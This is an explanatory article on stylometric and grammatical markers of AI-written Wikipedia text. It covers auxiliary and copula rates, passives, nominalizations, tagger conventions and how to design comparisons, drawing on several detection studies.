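# Grammatical Markers of AI-Written Encyclopedia Articles: Auxiliary Verbs, Passive Voice, Nouns and Sentence Structure

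## The question and the grammar it rests on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an encyclopedia article on almost any subject in seconds. Their sentences are usually correct, and a single one seldom looks odd. Across many articles, though, the models use on average fewer helping verbs such as "was" and "can", fewer passive sentences and more nouns than human editors do. A marker is a countable feature whose rate differs between human and model text. Counting markers is part of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, which scholars have used since the nineteenth century to date Plato's dialogues and to argue over who wrote disputed works.

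The two passages below describe the same bridge. Both are invented, the first in the style of a human Wikipedia editor and the second in the style of a chatbot.

> Hollin Bridge is a stone bridge over the River Wenn in northern England. It was built in 1890 and was widened in 1934. It can carry lorries of up to 18 tonnes. The bridge was repaired after a flood damaged one of its piers in 1968.

> Hollin Bridge is a stone bridge over the River Wenn in northern England, serving as a vital link for local communities. Its completion in 1890 and subsequent widening in 1934 strengthened regional transportation, enabling the movement of lorries of up to 18 tonnes. Flood damage to one pier prompted a restoration in 1968, underscoring the vulnerability of historic infrastructure.

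Both passages give the same dates and tonnage, but the first has five helping verbs in 46 words (counting "is"), while the second has one in 59. The first also has three passives ("was built", "was widened" and "was repaired"), and the second has none. The first has 12 nouns, including names, and the second has 21, six of which are noun forms of verbs or adjectives ("completion", "widening", "transportation", "movement", "restoration" and "vulnerability"). Every sentence in the second passage ends with an "-ing" phrase, and its sentences average about 20 words, compared with 11 or 12 in the first.

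Real pairs seldom differ this neatly on every count, but the habits do occur. Volunteer editors have collected examples on Wikipedia's advice page *Signs of AI writing*. In one, an art gallery "serves as" an exhibition space where "is" would do. In another, an article on an Indian railway station ends a sentence with "reflecting its continued relevance in the regional and national transportation landscape".

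### Who needs an answer, and to which question

Wikipedia's editors have the most immediate use for markers, because English Wikipedia has barred most model-written article text since March 2026 and someone has to decide which pages fall under the ban. Researchers want to know how much of the encyclopedia has changed. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) followed pages in eight subject categories, from art to sports, through yearly snapshots from 2018 to 2025. Companies and laboratories that build training data also have an interest, because Wikipedia is in the training data of most language models. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning that models may deteriorate if they train on uncurated machine text, which researchers call model collapse.

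These people are asking different things, and much confusion about AI writing comes from answering one question with evidence for another.

Someone who studies the whole encyclopedia needs to know whether one group of texts differs from another on average. Huang and colleagues, for example, had two models revise Wikipedia's best-rated articles and found fewer auxiliary verbs afterwards. Because this was an experiment, the drop can be attributed to the models. They also found a marginal decline in auxiliaries on real Wikipedia pages between 2020 and 2025, but changes in human habits could also have contributed to that trend, and the researchers describe some of their analyses as correlational.

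Classifying a single article is much harder than detecting an average difference between groups. Suppose auxiliaries make up 9% of the words in human articles and 7.5% in model articles, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points among the articles in each group. With 100 articles per group, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/100), or about 0.28 points. The 1.5-point gap is more than five times as large, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But suppose each article is labeled model-written if its rate is below the midpoint, 8.25%. The midpoint is only 0.375 standard deviations from each average, so if the rates follow a normal curve, about 35% of the articles in each group will be mislabeled. Collecting more articles would make the estimated averages more precise but would not reduce this error.

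Combining many features makes detection much more accurate. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, on 66 features. It misclassified 4.2% of model texts and 9.8% of human texts, though the test texts were of the same kinds, and by the same models, as the training texts. Quaremba and colleagues tested four ready-made detectors on Wikipedia text. All four exceeded 93% accuracy on articles generated from a bare request for a Wikipedia article. Accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%, where chance is 50%, on text from realistic editing tasks such as summarising an article or neutralising a biased sentence.

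Even a perfect score on style would not settle who wrote an article. In the classic cases of stylometry, such as the disputed *Federalist Papers*, scholars chose between a few named candidates whose other writings they could study. A Wikipedia article may come from any of thousands of editors, from one of dozens of models, or from several of them in turn. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, treat authorship as a matter of degree. They compute an edit ratio, roughly the share of words that differ between a human original and its revised version, from 0 for untouched human text to 1 for text wholly from a model. Their style-based classifier had an AUC of 0.97 when separating human text from fully generated text, and 0.80 when separating human text from model-edited text. (AUC is the chance that a random model text gets a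 higher machine score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

People also pick up the style. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Tom Juzek notes that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", have also become more common in conversational podcasts, which are unlikely to be scripted by a model. A scientist who writes "delve" may have picked it up from recent reading.

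So an estimate for the whole encyclopedia can be made from averages alone. Someone building training data has to classify individual articles but can tolerate errors, since losing some human articles from a large collection does little harm. When an editor makes an error, however, it affects a particular volunteer.

### The grammatical terms

Seven terms cover most of what the markers count.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
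|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verb | A helping verb that adds tense, possibility or voice to a main verb | "can" in "Penguins can swim" |
| Copula | A form of "to be" that links a subject to a description | "is" in "Paris is a city" |
| Passive | A clause whose subject undergoes the action | "The abbey was founded by monks" |
| Agentless passive | A passive that leaves out the doer | "The bridge was built in 1890" |
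| Nominalization | A noun made from a verb or an adjective | "destruction" from "destroy", "robustness" from "robust" |
| Subordinate clause | A clause that depends on another clause | "after a flood damaged a pier" in "It closed after a flood damaged a pier" |
| Present participial clause | A subordinate clause around an "-ing" verb | "linking two towns" in "The road runs north, linking two towns" |

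Not every "-ing" word forms a participial clause. In "the council is linking the towns", "linking" is part of the main verb, with the auxiliary "is". In "linking the towns took years", the "-ing" phrase is the subject. A program that searched only for the ending would count both along with real participial clauses.

Researchers therefore count with a part-of-speech tagger, software that labels each word by its grammatical role. For "The bridge was built in 1890", a typical tagger returns determiner, noun, auxiliary, verb, preposition, number. One word in six is an auxiliary, a rate of about 17%. Many taggers also label the copula as an auxiliary, so they count one in "Paris is a city", although "is" has no main verb to help there. As a result, published auxiliary rates often mix the two uses.

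Measuring sentence structure requires another tool, a parser, which draws a diagram of how the words depend on one another, called a parse tree. In "The road runs north", the verb "runs" is at the top, "road" depends on "runs", and "the" depends on "road". The longest path down has two links, so the tree has a depth of two. Adding "linking two towns" creates a longer path, from "runs" to "linking" to "towns" to "two", which makes the depth three. Other parsers group words into phrases instead, and their depths are larger for the same sentence.

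The markers overlap. Every standard passive with "to be" contains an auxiliary, so a writer who changes "The bridge was built in 1890" to "Construction of the bridge took place in 1890" removes a passive and an auxiliary and adds a nominalization. Huang and colleagues give a similar example for the copula, in which "demonstrates significance" replaces "is important". Three markers that change together may therefore reflect a single habit, and counting them as three separate pieces of evidence would overstate the case.

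### Base models and instruction tuning

A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Given "The bridge opened in", it will continue with a plausible year. Instruction tuning is further training on requests and good responses. Given "Write an article about Hollin Bridge", an instruction-tuned model writes an article, whereas a base model might just add more requests of the same sort. The models behind ChatGPT and its competitors are all instruction-tuned.

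The distinction matters because the markers seem to come mostly from the tuning. Reinhart and colleagues gave models about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human had written next. They could test both base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3. The base versions used most grammatical features at close to human rates. The tuned versions and OpenAI's GPT-4o, also a tuned model, did not. They used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. Bigger and smaller versions of the same model had much the same style.

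It is less clear why tuning would do this, partly because companies do not publish the details. Juzek and his colleague Zina Ward suspect that the cause is the people who rate answers during training. When they imitated that stage with recruited raters, the raters favoured answers that contained typical AI words. The experiment concerned vocabulary, so extending its result to grammar is a guess. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compared two generations of models with *New York Times* articles and found less varied syntax in the newer, tuned generation than in the older, untuned one. Tuning may not explain that difference, because model generations also differ in many other ways.

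### Biber's method

The 66 features that Reinhart and colleagues counted come from Douglas Biber, a linguist who wanted to describe how types of text differ. A register is a variety of language that belongs to a situation, such as conversation, news or academic writing. In a 1988 book, Biber proposed that a register is defined by its profile of rates across dozens of features rather than by any single feature. These include average word length, nominalizations, agentless passives and hedges such as "almost".

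The procedure starts with counting each feature in a text and converting the count to a rate, usually per 1,000 words. Rare and common features then need a common scale, so the analyst subtracts the average rate in a large reference collection and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (rate in the text − average rate) / standard deviation

If passives average 10 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 6, a text with 16 scores +1. Biber then looked for features that rise and fall together and combined them into dimensions. The best known runs from "involved" language, full of contractions and "I" and "you", to "informational" language, full of nouns, prepositions and long words. Phone calls fall near the involved end and official documents near the informational end.

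The method can be used to measure how far language model text differs from human text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compare the two on Biber's dimensions. They scale the gap by how much two consecutive stretches of human text differ, since a person's writing varies from one page to the next. A model has imitated the style if its text differs from human text by no more than this normal variation. They would also count model text that is much more uniform than human text as a failed imitation, even if its average is right.

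The choice of register can change the result. Human writers adapt to the occasion, but models "don't necessarily adapt to the writing style", as Reinhart told Johndrow in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*. A model that always writes dense, noun-heavy prose will look very strange in a television script and much less strange in a legal brief. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) therefore compares models and humans one register at a time, using a 67-feature version of Biber's list.

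### Why encyclopedias are a special case

Encyclopedic prose sits near the formal end of Biber's scale. It has many nouns, hardly any "I" or "you", and frequent passives, because the reader of an article on a bridge usually wants to know when it was built, not who built it. A model that makes text more formal therefore has less room to change it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that model-written essays had half as many pronouns as human-written ones and 14% more nouns, largely because first-person experience disappeared. When Huang and colleagues had models revise Wikipedia articles, nouns rose and pronouns fell only slightly. Passives and auxiliaries, by contrast, have more room to fall, because encyclopedias use plenty of them.

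Figures from other registers therefore need checking before anyone applies them to Wikipedia. The main collection of Reinhart and colleagues covers academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts, but no encyclopedia articles. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* also lacks them, though it includes conversation, research papers, how-to guides, stories and news.

Models have also learned from the articles used as the human side of the comparison. Wikipedia was one of the five datasets used to train GPT-3, the 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT. Models tend to replace "is" with "serves as" or "represents", but Wikipedia's guide makes an exception for article openings of the form "X is a ...", because their training data contains so many of them. The invented chatbot passage about Hollin Bridge therefore begins exactly as the human one does. Imitation also puts human writers under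 suspicion. The technology news site The Decoder explains in its account of the guide that people sometimes use the same phrasing as chatbots on their own, since chatbots learned it from people.

Fully generated articles can still be detected. Shan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of five kinds of text, and the one for Wikipedia reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 92.6% for scientific abstracts and 95.8% for short stories. But the most dependable signals across their tests were variety of vocabulary and evenness of word frequencies. Only one of their 14 features, the depth of the parse tree, was syntactic, so we can infer little from these scores about how well auxiliaries, passives or nominalizations would do.

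## Choosing texts to compare

Each figure for a marker measures a difference between human and model texts. If only the human texts include bibliographies, or if the humans wrote about wars and the model wrote about bridges, the figure also reflects those differences. Most of the work of measuring a marker is therefore choosing comparable texts before counting anything.

### The human text

Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, so a researcher can take the last version from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), a test collection for detectors of model text, does this for the English, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions. Huang and colleagues gave their models the versions from 1 January 2022. A newer snapshot would contain an unknown share of model text, which would make markers look weaker than they are. In the earlier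 example, auxiliaries were 9% of words in human articles and 7.5% in model articles. If a model wrote one in ten of the supposedly human articles, their average would fall to 8.85%, and the gap would shrink from 1.5 points to 1.35.

Automated accounts, or bots, edited Wikipedia long before chatbots arrived, so even early text may not have been written by a person. For *TSM-Bench*, the successor to *WETBench*, Quaremba and colleagues also excluded bot-edited text, very short articles and passages without a reference.

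Leftover references can distort the comparison more than a few stray model articles. An entry such as "Smith, J. (1998). Bridges of England. London" is nearly all names and has no auxiliary. Suppose a human article has 1,000 words of prose with 90 auxiliaries, a rate of 9%, and the cleaning script leaves in 300 words of references. The measured rate falls to 6.9%, below the model's 7.5%, so the human article wrongly appears to use auxiliaries less often. Huang and colleagues deleted the sections headed "References", "See also", "Further reading", "External links", "Notes" and "Footnotes". In *WETBench*, Quaremba and colleagues dropped list articles and, for their paragraph collection, any block of text under three sentences. They worked from the finished web page because extracting text from Wikipedia's raw markup often goes wrong.

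The human and AI texts should be formatted the same way, because a detector that relies on formatting learns very little about grammar. When Quaremba and colleagues trained a detector on whole articles that a model had written on request, the detector relied heavily on "==" and "#", which mark section headings in Wikipedia's markup and in the Markdown that chatbots use.

Simple English Wikipedia, a separate edition in basic vocabulary and short sentences, has to stay in its own group. Huang and colleagues collected 6,690 Featured Articles, the ones Wikipedia's editors rate highest, and the 2,029 Simple English versions that existed for them. If, for example, sentences averaged 22 words in the first group and 14 in the second, pooling all 8,719 articles as "human Wikipedia" would give an average of about 20. A model that matched the Featured Articles at 22 words would then appear to write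 longer sentences than humans do.

Featured Articles are also unusually polished, so a new page about a village railway station will not read like one. A random sample is safer for conclusions about ordinary pages. *WETBench* drew 100,000 articles per language at random, of which 67,267 in English remained after filtering.

### Revision and generation

Huang and colleagues used two procedures. In the first, they gave the Featured and Simple English texts to both OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with the instruction "Revise the following sentences:". The prompt did not mention an encyclopedia or suggest what needed improving. In the second, GPT-4o-mini alone wrote new articles. They told it to "Generate a Wikipedia-style article titled {title}", with the real title filled in, and to "return only the article body in plain text".

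Revisions are useful for comparison because they keep the subject and most of the facts the same, though how many facts survive depends on the model. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues had both models revise news stories and then tested whether GPT-4o-mini could answer factual questions from the result. For stories from 2024, it answered 96% correctly from the originals, 96% from GPT-4o-mini's revisions and 89% from Gemini's. Gemini also cut more auxiliaries when it revised Wikipedia. Some of that cut may come from dropping clauses rather than rewording them, and the marker rate alone cannot distinguish the two causes.

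To estimate word frequency, the researchers ran the models on only the first section of each article. Openings have many sentences like "Paris is a city", while a history section further down has more like "The walls were rebuilt". A rate measured in openings may therefore not hold for the rest of the page.

A comparison of originals with revisions also needs a control, because human editors change things too. The Wikipedia experiment lacks one, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* includes it. In 2021, 86 university students had written essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and written second drafts. Three models were given the same first drafts and comments, with five kinds of instruction ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections only. The students' changes in meaning were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were larger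 and mostly went the same way, even under the lightest instructions. Asked only to fix grammar, Claude Haiku changed a sentence in which the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons to one in which the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A similar control should be possible for encyclopedia articles, since Wikipedia's page histories contain many human copy-edits.

Generating text from only a title removes any influence of the original wording, but the result shares the original's subject and hardly any of its facts. In *WETBench*, Quaremba and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia section and scored its factual agreement with the human paragraph from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.06 when given just the article and section titles, and 0.38 when the prompt also contained questions drawn from the human paragraph and relevant passages from the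 web.

Many pages on Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, are model rewrites of Wikipedia articles, so the two can be compared outside the laboratory. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) compares them by how well a compression program can shrink the text, a measure of repetitiveness. The difference appeared in the early sentences and gradually disappeared as the researchers included more of each page, because the model had altered the later parts less. Anyone who labels a whole Grokipedia page "model text" will therefore underestimate how strong the markers are.

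### Continuation

Reinhart and colleagues used a procedure between these two. They had a model continue a human passage and compared the result with the author's own next passage. They did this with six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 in two sizes). The prompt constrains the style much more than a title does, and it includes none of the comparison text.

The researchers started with 12,000 English texts, 2,000 from each of the six genres in their main collection. They kept the 8,290 texts (69%) for which all six models returned something usable. Each text has two human passages and six model passages, for a total of 66,320 passages. A second corpus, drawn from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, has 76,920 passages based on 9,615 texts in eight registers, including magazines, web pages and subtitles. Neither corpus has a category for encyclopedia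 articles, and *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of such research, cautions that the features of model text may vary with genre and language.

The missing 31% matter to anyone who copies this design, because models sometimes refused to continue violent or sexually explicit texts (Reinhart 2025, *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*). Dropping the whole text, including the human passages, keeps the remaining comparison fair. On Wikipedia, though, the refusals would probably fall on articles about massacres and sex crimes, where sentences like "forty people were killed" are common, and the resulting passive rate would not apply to those articles.

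The fiction comes from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books that mostly date from before the 1930s. The models had a sample of the old style to follow, but where they used modern English instead, the difference would count as a trait of AI even though it came from a century of language change.

Careless handling of model output can also distort the comparison. The tuned Llama models used "continuation" about 30 to 50 times as often as people did, partly because some answers began with "Here is the continuation of the text". A program that finds nominalizations by their endings will also count this word, because it ends in "-tion". The smaller base version of Llama 3 used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated it 308 times. Deleting the preambles fixes the first problem, and taking the median of per-document rates helps with the second.

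### Editing tasks

In *WETBench*, Quaremba and colleagues assumed that few editors ask a chatbot for a complete article and paste it in, a practice that Wikipedia's own guidance discourages. They therefore had models do three tasks that editors had described as promising uses. The models wrote the opening paragraph of a new section, using questions and web passages as above. They also summarised articles into lead sections, the introductions at the top of the page, and rewrote biased sentences or paragraphs in neutral language, with the instruction "Make as few changes as possible". GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B each did all three tasks. For most combinations of task and language, the researchers sampled 2,700 human texts, and the models produced 101,940 texts in all.

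They then ran detectors on the result, some trained on examples of the same task and others zero-shot, meaning they score a text without such training. The English averages across the four models were as follows, where 50% is chance.

| Task | Trained detectors | Zero-shot detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article into a lead section | 90% | 58–62% |
| Write the opening paragraph of a section | 85% | 55–61% |
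| Neutralise a paragraph | 77% | 55–60% |
| Neutralise a single sentence | 61% | 52–56% |

Accuracy falls as the model's share of the wording falls. When human editors neutralised English sentences, they deleted 14% of the words on average and added 7%, and the models were imitating these light edits. Accuracy also depends on text length, as the last two rows show. A 20-word sentence can have an auxiliary rate of 5% or 10% but nothing in between, so a marker rate for one sentence is close to useless.

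In *WETBench*, trained detectors got one of their best scores on Mistral's Vietnamese paragraphs, identifying them with 98% accuracy, far above their results for GPT-4o mini. When the researchers read the texts, they found that Mistral had often ignored the instructions, stopping mid-sentence or answering in English. A very large gap can come from faulty output like this, so it is a good reason to read twenty of the texts.

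Findings from one writing task do not carry over well to another. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba and colleagues added a task in which the model completes a half-finished human paragraph, then trained detectors on one task and tested them on the others. In English, average accuracy across tasks was 72.1% for summaries, 60.5% for opening paragraphs and close to chance for the remaining two. A detector trained on articles that a model wrote from a bare request reached at most 73.3% on the task-based English texts. The detectors were neural networks that learn their own cues, and the study did not count auxiliaries or passives. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that a marker will show the same gap between human and AI text in summaries as in generated articles.

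The tasks are based on what editors said in interviews and surveys. Quaremba and colleagues concede they have no evidence that editors systematically use models in these ways. They also left out translation, a common way of filling gaps between language editions.

### Why the same marker can rise and fall

Suppose a model uses a fifth fewer passives than a human would, whatever the subject. Two out of three experiments could still show a rise in passives, as the invented figures below illustrate.

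Articles about buildings contain history and physical description. In the human text, 30% of the history sentences and 10% of the description sentences are passive. In the model's text, the rates are 24% and 8%. The human article is half history and half description, so 20% of its sentences are passive.

| Procedure | Model text | Human text beside it | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Half history, half description: 16% | The original article: 20% | Falls by 4 points |
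| Generation from the title | Four-fifths history: 20.8% | The original article: 20% | Rises by 0.8 points |
| Continuation | Half history, half description: 16% | The human's next passage, all description: 10% | Rises by 6 points |

The habit is the same in every row. It is visible in the revision because the model has to keep the article's mix of content. The generated article contains more history, which hides the habit, and the continuation stays on history after the human author had moved on. Across thousands of texts, such mismatches cancel out if they are random, but encyclopedia articles tend to follow a set order, with history before or after description depending on the subject. If models and editors order their material differently, the mismatch will persist however large the sample is. Comparing history sections only with history sections would remove most of it.

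The starting text can also determine whether revision raises or lowers a measure. When GPT-4o-mini revised Simple English articles, their sentences became more complex, while Featured Articles barely changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model holds complexity at a certain level. If so, revision would raise complexity in texts that began below that level and lower it in texts that began above it. A finding that models lengthen sentences would then hold for plain text but not for an article whose sentences were already very long.

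So the procedure should match the suspected use. Revision fits editors who paste in their own draft to be polished, and generation fits pages that appear complete overnight. Where nobody knows how people used the models, an experiment can be checked against real changes in the texts over time. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) does this for research papers. It uses the same set of features to compare papers from two periods and to compare human papers with model paraphrases of them. Adverbial clauses and punctuation were among the strongest signals in both comparisons. On Wikipedia, experiments and real changes agree for auxiliaries but not for passives, which became less common when models revised articles but did not follow the same pattern in the encyclopedia itself.

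### Checklist

- Take human text from before 30 November 2022, and exclude bot edits.
- Pair each model text with a human text on the same subject. If the model writes from a prompt, give it the facts as well as the title.
- Remove references, lists, tables, headings and markup from both sides with the same script. Delete chatbot preambles.
- Report Simple English, Featured and ordinary articles separately.
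- Compare openings with openings and history sections with history sections.
- Cut both sides to similar lengths. Quaremba and colleagues cut texts to 160 tokens (words or pieces of words) when comparing across domains, while Reinhart and colleagues used passages of about 500 words.
- Publish the exact prompt, the model version and the number of outputs discarded, with the reasons.
- Keep revision, generation and continuation apart in the results, and do the same for each model. In Reinhart and colleagues' data the GPT-4o models joined clauses with "and" less often than people did, and the Llama models did so more often.
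- Measure human text against human text with the same procedure. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* uses consecutive passages by one author for this, and a revision study can use human second drafts. A marker that differs as much between two human samples as between human and model is of no use.
- Read a random handful of pairs before trusting any number.

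## Counting auxiliary verbs and forms of "to be"

The auxiliary rate is the number of words in the cleaned text that a part-of-speech tagger labels as auxiliaries, divided by the total number of words. The result depends heavily on the tagger, because taggers follow different rules about which words count as auxiliaries.

### What the tagger counts

Many taggers follow Universal Dependencies, a project that publishes a set of grammatical labels for many languages. Its English page, *AUX*, counts as auxiliaries the modal verbs (such as "can", "might" and "would") and some uses of "be", "have", "do" and "get". "Has" is an auxiliary in "the bridge has collapsed" but a main verb in "the bridge has four arches". "Be" is almost always an auxiliary, even as a copula. The main exception is "be" in the sense of "exist", as in "there is a chapel on the bridge".

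Searching for a list of words cannot replace the tagger, because some words can be either auxiliaries or main verbs. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* gives the counts for a collection of English web text in which every word has a grammatical label. "Have" occurs there 1,608 times as an auxiliary and 1,662 times as a main verb.

The treatment of copulas has changed over time. Universal Dependencies originally grouped them with the main verbs, and version 2 of the Universal Dependencies guidelines moved them to the auxiliaries. The older Penn Treebank tags, which many English taggers still use, have a separate tag only for modals, so "is", "has" and "did" get the same tags as ordinary verbs. This invented sentence of 20 words shows the effect:

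> There is a toll on the old bridge, which is narrow, was repaired in 1968 and can carry small lorries.

| Way of counting | Words that count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Dependencies, current rules | "is" (narrow), "was", "can" | 15% |
| Universal Dependencies, earlier rules | "was", "can" | 10% |
| Penn Treebank modal tag | "can" | 5% |
| Any form of "to be" | "is", "is", "was" | 15% |

The top and bottom rows give the same rate for different sets of words. Some programs also include punctuation in the total. The sentence has two commas and a full stop, so three auxiliaries would then be 13% of 23 items instead of 15% of 20 words.

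The rules matter just as much in a large collection. Under the earlier rules, Universal Dependencies reported 9,748 auxiliaries in the web texts, about 4% of the total. It now reports 15,925, or 6%, a 63% increase. The texts hardly changed, since "be" occurs about 9,500 times in both versions, but it was tagged as a main verb 6,553 times under the old rules and only 463 times under the current ones. A human rate from one study is therefore comparable with a model rate from another only if both studies used the same rules.

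A parser avoids much of this problem because it also labels each auxiliary's function. In the current version of the web collection, 37% of auxiliaries are copulas, 51% are ordinary helpers, and most of the rest belong to passives. Reporting copulas and helpers separately lets readers compare the results with studies that used either set of rules.

### Auxiliaries in revised Wikipedia articles

When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash revise Wikipedia articles, both models substantially reduced the share of auxiliary verbs and forms of "to be". Gemini reduced both more than GPT did.

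The researchers present these effect sizes in charts, not tables. They do not name their tagger, so it is unclear whether their auxiliary count includes copulas. The result for "to be" is safer, because a word search finds every form of the verb whatever the tagging rules. The two results are not independent, though, because 57% of all auxiliaries in the web collection are forms of "be". A model that avoids "is" and "was" will almost automatically lower both measures.

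Some auxiliaries disappear along with the content around them. Huang and colleagues describe a Wikinews story in which President Macron of France "questioned how the Ukrainians were expected to protect Kharkiv". In the model's revision, the statement "aligns with" remarks by Macron and the United Kingdom, which removes both the auxiliary "were" and Macron's question.

### "Is" and "are" in scientific abstracts

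*Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (Geng and Trotta, 2024) studied one million abstracts posted between May 2018 and January 2024 on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. Geng and Trotta divided the abstracts by date into 100 groups of 10,000 and counted the words in each. The counts of "is" and "are" were quite stable before 2023, then dropped by more than 10% during that year. Changes in research topics could explain why a technical noun becomes rarer, but Geng and Trotta find it implausible that such changes would affect "is" and "are".

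To test whether ChatGPT could have caused the drop, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite 10,000 abstracts from April to July 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The prompt was "Revise the following sentences:", as in the Wikipedia experiment. The table shows the average number of occurrences per abstract in the four largest fields.

| Field | "is" before and after | Change | "are" before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
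| Computer science | 2.01, 1.73 | −14% | 1.00, 0.83 | −17% |
| Mathematics | 1.78, 1.61 | −9% | 0.74, 0.71 | −5% |
| Astrophysics | 2.13, 1.90 | −11% | 1.39, 1.25 | −10% |
| Condensed matter physics | 2.00, 1.68 | −16% | 0.92, 0.80 | −13% |

Both words fell in every field. But the cuts are too small to explain the whole decline in real abstracts. Geng and Trotta estimate that by the end of their study period, about 35% of abstracts in computer science, the most affected field, had a ChatGPT-like style. If a model removes 14% of the uses of "is" from 35% of abstracts, the overall count falls by about 5%. The actual fall across all fields was at least twice that. Scientists may have used prompts that changed their text more than "revise" does, or some may have begun to avoid "is" in their own writing.

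The figures are also counts per abstract, not rates per 1,000 words. A model that shortened an abstract by 10% without changing its style would also remove about 10% of the "is" and "are". Anyone who repeats the experiment on encyclopedia articles should divide the counts by article length.

There is also some evidence on modals, again from abstracts. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports a marked decline from about 2024 in hedges such as "could", "might" and "possibly", mostly in abstracts that the researchers classed as likely to show a model's influence. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, qualifying words ended up 13.0% below the level projected from the earlier trend, and emphatic words 20.1% above it. Lists of hedges usually mix modals with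 adverbs, so these figures are only indirect evidence about auxiliaries. They may also have little relevance to Wikipedia, where articles on subjects such as bridges rarely need "might".

### "Serves as" for "is"

Wikipedia editors describe the same habit in their guide to signs of AI writing. Models often write "serves as", "stands as", "marks" or "represents" instead of "is", and "boasts", "features" or "offers" instead of "has". Sometimes the replacement is longer, such as "ventured into politics as a candidate" instead of "was a candidate". The guide's examples include a newspaper that "holds the distinction of being the first and oldest Malay-language tabloid". Editors notice the habit most in copy-edits, where a model rewrites a sentence that had nothing wrong with it.

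The auxiliary rate reflects only some of these cases. Changing "is" to "serves as" lowers it under the current Universal Dependencies rules, but not under the earlier ones, which did not count copulas as auxiliaries. Changing "has four rooms" to "features four rooms" makes no difference under either, because "has" is a main verb there. The newspaper sentence still contains the copula "being", so it has as many auxiliaries as "is the first and oldest". A researcher studying this habit should also search for the replacement phrases themselves and read the matches, because some uses are ordinary, as when a politician "represents" a constituency.

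The safest course is to count an article's first sentence separately from the rest. The exception for openings of the form "X is a ..." comes from an earlier wording of Wikipedia's guide. According to the later, more cautious wording, openings skew the data, and models sometimes avoid "is" even there by writing "refers to", as if the article were about a word. For example, an article that editors have since deleted began "Catchment area (health) refers to the geographic area from which" a hospital draws its patients.

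### Two studies with opposite results

All the evidence above points to fewer auxiliaries in model text, but one of the most detailed studies found more. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) used 13,371 *New York Times* articles from October 2023 to January 2024. The human text was each article's lead paragraph, which summarises the story. Six models each received the headline and the first three words of that paragraph and continued until they stopped or reached 200 tokens. Four were versions of Meta's LLaMa with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the others were Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The researchers chose base models to study the effects of the first stage of training without those of instruction tuning.

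Stanza, a free language-analysis program, tagged all the text. Auxiliaries made up 3.81% of the human text and between 5.41% and 6.02% of the models' text, so the models used them 42% to 58% more often. The totals behind these rates include punctuation. Without it, the human rate is about 4.3% and the models' rates are about 6.1% to 6.9%.

Georgiou (2024), in *Differentiating Between Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts Using Automatically Extracted Linguistic Features*, found the opposite in a much smaller study. The human texts were five sample essays for IELTS, an English-language exam, written by professional teachers and averaging 310 words. GPT-4, through the ChatGPT website, wrote five essays of matching length on the same exam questions. Each of the teachers' essays had a higher auxiliary rate than any of GPT-4's. The average gap was 2.28 standard deviations, although with so few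 essays the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 3.97.

Georgiou reports a p-value of 0.0122 for auxiliaries, which is the probability of a separation this complete if the two sources did not differ. With five essays on each side, the test he used cannot give a much lower p-value. But he tested ten word classes, and a strict correction for that many tests would raise the value above 0.1. The finding is stronger as support for the results on abstracts and Wikipedia than as evidence on its own.

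| Study | Models | Human text | Task for the model | Result in model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Wikipedia articles | Revise | Fewer auxiliaries |
| Geng and Trotta | GPT-3.5 | Scientific abstracts | Revise | Fewer "is" and "are" |
| Georgiou | GPT-4 | Exam essays | Answer the exam question | Fewer auxiliaries |
| Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues | Six base models | News lead paragraphs | Continue from headline and three words | More auxiliaries |

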